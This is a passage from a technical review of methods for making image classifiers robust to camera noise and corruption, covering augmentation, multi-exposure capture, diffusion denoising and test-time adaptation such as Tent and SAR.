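| Ten times more labelled pictures | 59% | 54.8% | 62.8% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% | 53.2% |

Every method that helped with computed blur also helped with real blur. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues call this a "resounding validation" of computed tests, but the gains were not equally large. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error by 20 points on computed blur and by only 7 on real blurry photographs.

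The results on their other two datasets agree better with those of Taori and colleagues. On pictures of shopfronts, ordinary training gave an error of 28.6 per cent for pictures taken with an older camera and 56.7 per cent for pictures taken in France, where the buildings look different from those in the North American training set. DeepAugment raised these errors to 31.2 and 59.1 per cent, and AugMix lowered each by about one percentage point. On fashion photographs with changes in size, viewpoint and zoom, no method helped much more than would be expected from its higher score on ordinary pictures.

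The two groups disagree more about which natural changes matter than about the facts. Taori and colleagues also examined ImageNet-R and found a substantial effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix. ImageNetV2, by contrast, contains mostly ordinary photographs, and there is no obvious reason why training on distortions should help with them. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over when the natural change resembles the training distortions. They did not test this, but it fits both sets of results.

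The dispute doesn't settle the main question for noisy cameras, because neither group tested real low-light photographs separately. The closest evidence comes from Baek and colleagues' experiments with camera captures, in which fine-tuning with DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-C but slightly lowered it on real photographs.

### Training that starts with blurred pictures

All the methods so far use the same distortions throughout training. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues, 2025) changes them over time. Newborns see poorly and develop sharp vision gradually, so the network also starts with blurred pictures, which should force it to learn overall shapes before fine detail.

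On CIFAR-10, the network makes 200 passes through the training set. It trains only on strongly blurred pictures for 13 passes, then on milder blur for 27, and on mostly sharp pictures for the remaining 160. The later stages still include some blurred pictures, 20 per cent in the last stage, to keep the network from forgetting what it learned.

| Training | Clean error | Error on corrupted pictures |
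|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures only | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| Blurred first, with some blur later | 6.6% | 17.6% |
| Blurred first, no blur later | 20.2% | 23.5% |
| Sharp first, blurred later | 15.0% | 36.0% |
| 20 per cent blurred throughout | 6.2% | 18.0% |

In the last row, blurring a fifth of the pictures throughout training gave nearly all the benefit, with slightly better accuracy on clean pictures. The order of the pictures therefore accounts for about 0.4 points of the 7-point gain. The results are better evidence for ordinary augmentation with blur than for early blur, which Raj and colleagues take them to support.

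Blur-first training also raised the clean error more on larger pictures. In a single run with a ResNet-50 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reduced the error on corrupted pictures by 2.8 points but raised the clean error by 5.0. On CIFAR-10, results improved on corruptions including Gaussian and impulse noise but got worse on brightness and contrast. This matches what Yin and colleagues found when training made networks depend more on coarse patterns.

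### Robustness that fades during training

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that ordinary training destroys some of the robustness a network has at the start. In the network's first few layers, the features for a clean picture and its corrupted copy were fairly similar early in training, but became less so as training continued, most of all under strong corruption. AugMix hardly improved these layers. Its effect was almost entirely in the deeper ones, as was the effect of noise training in the experiments of Jang and colleagues.

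Yang and colleagues tried two remedies that do not use distorted pictures. The first stops training the early layers after a short time, while the deeper layers continue to learn. The second saves a copy of the early layers, restores it later in training and then trains those layers very slowly. On ImageNet-C, these raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2 to 42.5 and 43.1 per cent. AugMix gained about 9 points in the tests by Mintun and colleagues.

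The effect is better supported than the explanation for it. Yang and colleagues froze the early layers at different points, including before any training, and found that robustness was slightly better the earlier they did it. This suggests that layers with random weights work about as well as layers that had supposedly developed robust features. The simpler explanation is that training the early layers on clean pictures makes them more sensitive to corruption.

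Combining the second remedy with AugMix lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 71.7 to 68.9, but raised the corresponding score on ImageNet-C-bar from 74.0 to 75.1 and reduced clean accuracy by 2 points.

Yang and colleagues also compared several architectures on 100 ImageNet classes. These are results for the first remedy, and lower corruption scores are better:

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C, before and after | ImageNet-C-bar, before and after |
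|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 84.6% | 95.8 → 92.8 | 94.4 → 93.9 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 85.6% | 88.3 → 72.6 | 88.4 → 83.1 |
| MobileViT-S | 85.4% | 88.8 → 87.8 | 92.5 → 90.5 |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 91.6% | 73.7 → 68.0 | 66.3 → 62.9 |
| MambaOut-femto | 94.1% | 60.0 → 57.2 | 54.7 → 50.8 |

The choice of network mattered more than the remedy in most cases. MambaOut-femto without the remedy did better on both corrupted sets than the other four networks did with it, although its higher clean accuracy explains part of this. Wide ResNet-50 gained three times as much on ImageNet-C as on ImageNet-C-bar, even though the remedy uses no training distortions that could resemble either set. Resemblance between training distortions and test corruptions is therefore probably not the only reason gains are smaller on the newer ImageNet-C-bar.

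Gains also shrank on real street scenes. For the segmentation network DeepLabV3+, the remedies raised the score on synthetic corruptions of Cityscapes from 36.2 to 39.9. On real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, the average rose only from 42.4 to 42.5. The score on night scenes, where sensor noise is most likely, rose from 14.6 to 15.5, far below the same network's 62.3 in fog.

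## Adjusting the camera, the image or the model at the time of use

Training with distortions requires developers to guess which conditions a network will encounter. During use, a system can respond to the actual conditions by photographing the scene again with different camera settings, cleaning the image before recognition, or adjusting a small part of the model to suit the incoming images. None of these methods requires labels for the new images.

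### Choosing an exposure by the model's confidence

Baek and colleagues, who photographed ImageNet pictures from a screen and from prints, also developed a camera controller called Lens. It takes these steps:

1. Photograph the scene with several combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture.
2. Run the classifier on every photograph.
3. Score each photograph by the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class.
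4. Keep the photograph with the highest score, along with the classifier's answer.

If the classifier's top probabilities for three exposures are 0.41, 0.88 and 0.63, Lens keeps the second exposure. The classifier's weights do not change. Lens may choose different exposures of the same scene for two models, and some of the chosen pictures look far too dark or too bright to a person.

| Model | Screen, automatic exposure | Screen, Lens | Prints, automatic exposure | Prints, Lens |
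|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained with strong augmentation | 53.2% | 83.1% | 36.2% | 65.1% |
| OpenCLIP (large) | 79.0% | 93.0% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2 (large) | 84.3% | 93.1% | 62.8% | 82.9% |
| Average of 12 models | 59.8% | 85.6% | 34.2% | 59.8% |

Much of the gain on prints comes from abandoning automatic exposure. One fixed setting for every model and scene averaged 58.3 per cent on prints, only 1.5 points less than Lens. It averaged 73.4 per cent on the screen, so choosing a setting for each scene mattered more there. Baek and colleagues picked the fixed setting using the test labels, which a working system does not have, but a developer could look for a similar one with a few labelled photographs. It is unknown how much of the gain, or of the losses on these photographs, comes from noise.

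Taking multiple exposures adds time. Baek and colleagues give 2.41 seconds for all 27, which is exactly the sum of the shutter times and so leaves out the time needed to read the sensor, move the aperture and transfer the files. The 18 exposures with the fastest shutter speeds take only 0.16 seconds. Using only these hardly changed the accuracy of a small ResNet-18 on the screen (73.7 per cent, against 73.8 with all 27) but reduced it from 34.6 to 25.1 per cent on prints, presumably because the dimmer prints needed the slow shutter. The classifier also has to process up to 27 pictures instead of one. Baek and colleagues assume this adds no time because a processor can handle the pictures together, but a small device may not have the capacity.

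Lens fails when the model is confident and wrong. ResNet-50 classified at least one of the 27 photographs correctly for 63.1 per cent of the prints, but Lens picked a correctly classified photograph for only 43.3 per cent. For about a fifth of the prints, then, a misclassified photograph had higher confidence than any correctly classified one. No selector could close this whole gap in practice, because 27 attempts also give the model more chances to be right by luck. For images shown on the screen, ResNet-50 classified at least one photograph correctly in 92.4 per cent of cases, higher than its accuracy on the original files.

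### Several exposures for vision-language models

Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, extended this approach to CLIP and tried to reduce the dependence on confidence. Their method, MVP, compares the features of each photograph with stored averages from ordinary ImageNet pictures. For photograph i, the score is

S_i = −(1/L) Σ over layers l of (‖μ_il − μ_l‖² + ‖v_il − v_l‖²)

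where μ_il and v_il are the mean and variance of the features in layer l, μ_l and v_l are the stored values, and L is the number of layers. A score near zero means that the photograph produces features much like those of a normal picture. MVP keeps the best few photographs, makes altered copies of each, discards the copies with the least certain predictions and takes a majority vote among the rest. In a vote, one very confident mistake counts no more than any other answer.

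| Method, with CLIP | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 49.0% | 37.7% |
| Automatic exposure, best adaptation after capture | 58.2% | 41.7% |
| Lens | 82.5% | 61.1% |
| Lens, best adaptation after capture | 84.9% | 65.2% |
| MVP | 87.9% | 67.3% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because both use several exposures and some further adaptation. MVP's advantage there is 2 to 3 points, much smaller than the gain from controlling the camera at all. Altering the colour and brightness of automatic exposures in software did not help, since software cannot restore what the sensor failed to record, and in most cases it lowered accuracy.

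With only six exposures, MVP still scored 86.7 per cent on the screen and 63.8 per cent on prints. Im and colleagues recommend it for static scenes such as industrial inspection. In a moving scene, objects would shift between exposures. The researchers tested CLIP as a classifier, so the gain could differ for a model that answers written questions about a picture.

### Denoising and contrast equalisation

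A system that can't take another photograph can still try to clean the one it has. In one of the experiments for ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a standard denoiser called non-local means before a ResNet-50. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of other pixels:

x̂_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j, with w_ij proportional to exp(−‖P_i − P_j‖² / h²)

Here P_i is the small image patch around pixel i, and h sets how different two patches can be and still count as similar. Averaging similar patches cancels independent noise. But if h is large enough for the denoiser to remove noise of 10 brightness steps, the denoiser also smooths away fur or fabric texture that varies by only 3 steps.

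Hendrycks and Dietterich set the denoiser's strength from an estimate of the noise in each picture, so clean pictures should have stayed almost the same. Even so, the mean corruption error rose from 76.7 to 82.1. In their explanation, the denoiser removed subtle detail even from pictures without noise, and the loss on the other corruptions outweighed the gain on noise. A denoiser might therefore still help a camera whose only problem is noise, but keeping it always on without a reliable way to recognise when noise is present can do more harm than good.

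Contrast equalisation did better, lowering the mean corruption error from 76.7 to 74.5 and leaving the error on clean pictures almost unchanged. Hendrycks and Dietterich used a version called CLAHE, which spreads out the brightness values within each small region of the picture and limits how much it amplifies the contrast. However, they first fine-tuned the whole network on equalised pictures for five passes through the training set, so this is not purely an adjustment at the time of use. They also report no network that had the same extra training on ordinary pictures, so it is unclear how much of the 2.2-point gain came from equalisation.

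### Cleaning with diffusion models

Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, are a more powerful kind of denoiser. During training, a program mixes a clean picture x₀ with Gaussian noise ε,

x_t = √a x₀ + √(1 − a) ε

with a smaller share a of the picture at each later step t, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

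*Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model to clean pictures for a classifier. The method, DDA, first adds noise to the incoming picture, which covers the camera's grain. The diffusion model then removes all the noise step by step, while a filter keeps the broad shapes close to the original's. The system averages the classifier's probabilities for the original and cleaned pictures, which limits the damage if the cleaning goes wrong.

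Yu, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringTTA*, added a selection step. Their method cleans four copies of the picture in parallel and repeatedly favours those for which the classifier's probability is concentrated on the classes it first thought likely. They compared it with DDA and with DiffPure, an older method designed to remove adversarial perturbations. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5:

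| Corruption | No cleaning | DiffPure | DDA | SteeringTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.2% | 5.0% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| Shot noise | 8.2% | 6.0% | 51.4% | 53.4% |
| Defocus blur | 12.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| Fog | 21.4% | 1.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Frost | 20.8% | 12.8% | 27.6% | 29.4% |
| All 15 | 18.4% | 12.9% | 31.1% | 31.6% |

DDA raised accuracy almost tenfold under strong Gaussian noise, but did not improve it under blur and slightly lowered it under fog. This fits the frequency explanation, since DDA rebuilds fine patterns and preserves coarse ones. Under Gaussian noise, DDA and SteeringTTA differed by 11 images out of 500 in a single run, so it is uncertain which performs better. DDA's gain also varies between studies. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, measured a rise in accuracy from 2.2 to 32.1 per cent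 under the same noise.

Cleaning can make an image harder to classify, as it did with a picture of a salamander covered in frost. The ResNet-50 first misclassified the animal as a black and gold garden spider, but the correct label was among its top five predictions. DDA treated the frost as part of the scene and strengthened it. The classifier's top prediction then became "spider web", and the salamander dropped out of its top 25.

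*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, a 2025 paper on removing adversarial perturbations, describes a related problem in which cleaning can make a classifier mislabel an unfamiliar image that it would otherwise get right. This happens because diffusion models tend to produce images like those in their training data. It matters for a machine that inspects unusual parts, for example.

The method is too slow for most robots. Niu and colleagues needed 146,220 seconds on one graphics processor to clean and classify 50,000 pictures with DDA, or about 2.9 seconds per picture. A robot whose camera runs at 30 frames a second has only 0.033 seconds per picture. Newer versions, such as Decorruptor-CM, use fewer steps. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Decorruptor-CM as a faster model distilled from a slower one.

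### Recomputing the averages in batch normalisation

Adjusting the model is much cheaper, and in networks with batch normalisation the simplest adjustment involves no training at all. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each feature z:

z′ = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

During training, μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the current batch, while γ and β are learned numbers. In use, the network normally takes μ and σ from averages stored during training, which may not match noisy pictures. Suppose a feature that responds to fine edges has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean pictures, and noise raises these to 5 and 2. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the stored averages turn a value of 7 on a noisy picture into (7 − 2)/1 = 5, far outside the range that later layers were trained on. Averages from noisy pictures turn it into (7 − 5)/2 = 1.

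Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recomputed the averages from the incoming pictures, which needs no labels. Since a few pictures give unreliable averages, they blended the new values with the stored ones:

μ̄ = (N μ_stored + n μ_new) / (N + n)

and treated the variance in the same way. Here n is the number of incoming pictures, and N is the number of pictures that the stored value counts for. With N = 16 and n = 8, the mean in the example would move from 2 to 3.

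Recomputing the averages lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 62.2 with a large sample, to 65.0 with eight images and to 71.4 with one. The large-sample result is slightly better than the 63.4 that adversarial noise training achieved alone, and combining the two methods lowered the error to 53.6. Recomputing the averages also lowered the error of a network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, from 53.6 to 45.4. Since a change of scale and offset restores so many correct answers, much of the information needed for recognition must survive the corruption.

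But the recomputed averages help only if the incoming pictures are degraded in the same way. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all the corruptions and severities, a ResNet-50's error barely changed, from 61.1 to 60.9 per cent. Recomputation also didn't help networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and it raised the largest one's mean corruption error from 45.7 to 47.3.

### Minimising entropy

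Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went a step further and also adjusted γ and β, which make up less than 1 per cent of a network's weights. Without labels, Tent cannot measure the error, so it reduces the entropy of the predictions instead:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c, summed over the classes c

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03, while the more confident 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39. For each batch, Tent recomputes the averages, makes its predictions, and then changes γ and β slightly in the direction that would have lowered the predictions' average entropy. The new values apply from the next batch.

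On ImageNet-C, Tent lowered the error to 44.0 per cent, compared with 49.9 for recomputed averages alone. Like Lens, it relies on confident predictions usually being right. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, most of its predictions were already wrong, and Tent raised the error from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested one network on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with 200 similarly corrupted pictures in each batch. Recomputing the averages raised accuracy by 12.2 points and Tent raised it by 13.3, so most of the gain came from recomputing the averages. Accuracy improved most on noisy pictures, by 26 points with recomputed averages and 28 with Tent, but by only about 5 on pictures with weather effects. Under the strongest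 impulse noise, accuracy rose from 27 per cent to 64 with recomputed averages and to 67 with Tent.

Both methods slightly worsened results in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast that the network already handled well. Tent did 1.1 points worse at the mildest brightness setting. These losses are small enough to accept for a camera that is only sometimes noisy.

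### Small batches, mixed corruptions and video

These gains depend on large batches of pictures that share one corruption and contain many classes. Niu and colleagues removed these conditions one at a time, using ImageNet-C at severity 5. They also tested networks with group or layer normalisation, which computes the averages within each picture. These networks store no training averages to recompute, but Tent can still adjust γ and β.

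| Network | Method | One picture at a time | Mixed corruptions | Pictures sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | None | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| | Tent | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | None | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| | Tent | 21.5% | 13.4% | 22.0% |
| | SAR | 34.5% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | None | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
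| | Tent | 47.7% | 16.5% | 47.3% |
| | SAR | 56.3% | 57.1% | 58.0% |

With batch normalisation, Tent's accuracy fell to chance on single pictures. The averages of one picture mostly reflect what it shows, so subtracting them removes information that the network needs. Schneider and colleagues avoided this by keeping most of the weight on the stored averages, which Tent discards. If a batch mixes foggy and noisy pictures, their average suits neither kind. If every picture in a batch shows a dog, the averages include whatever the dogs have in common, and subtracting them removes it.

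The other networks can collapse, which means they come to give every picture the same label with great confidence. This minimizes entropy. Collapse can happen under one kind of noise but not under another that looks similar. With single pictures, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy from 9.5 to 42.2 per cent under Gaussian noise, but lowered it from 6.7 to 1.0 per cent under shot noise.

Niu and colleagues' method, SAR, guards against collapse in three ways. It learns only from images for which the model's prediction entropy is below a threshold, favours adjustments that still work if the weights change slightly, and restores the original weights when the average entropy falls low enough to suggest collapse. Under shot noise, SAR reached 36.4 per cent accuracy, whereas Tent collapsed.

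Research in 2025 and 2026 continued to address the same weaknesses. *MoETTA* (2025) calls mixed ImageNet-C the standard test for mixed shifts and proposes a harder one that adds drawings, other renditions and some undegraded pictures. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) still uses single pictures, mixed corruptions and unbalanced classes as its difficult cases. Adding *MixTTA* (2026) to five existing methods improved four of them when the classes were unbalanced. It raised Tent's accuracy by 5.5 points, but the best combination averaged only 43.6 per cent.

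Robot video is a hard case for test-time adaptation because successive frames are nearly identical. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions in ordinary tests, by 14 to 23 points on average. When successive images were strongly related, Tent helped with none of the corruptions and accuracy fell by 12.65 per cent.

Adapting the model has also worked less well on real photographs than on computed corruptions. Baek and colleagues tested recomputed averages and Tent with a ResNet-18 on photographs taken with automatic exposure. Accuracy fell from 39.2 per cent to between 30.7 and 34.2 on photographs of a screen. It rose from 13.1 per cent to between 15.8 and 20.0 on photographs of prints, well below the 34.6 per cent that the same network reached with Lens. These results combine the effects of exposure and noise.

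For a known camera, a developer could avoid some of these problems by computing the batch-normalisation averages in advance. The developer would record unlabelled pictures of many different scenes at each gain setting, compute one set of averages per setting, and switch between the sets as the camera changes its gain. Each set would then reflect the noise rather than the scene in front of the robot. The studies above did not test this method, and it would not work for transformers with layer normalisation, which store no such averages.
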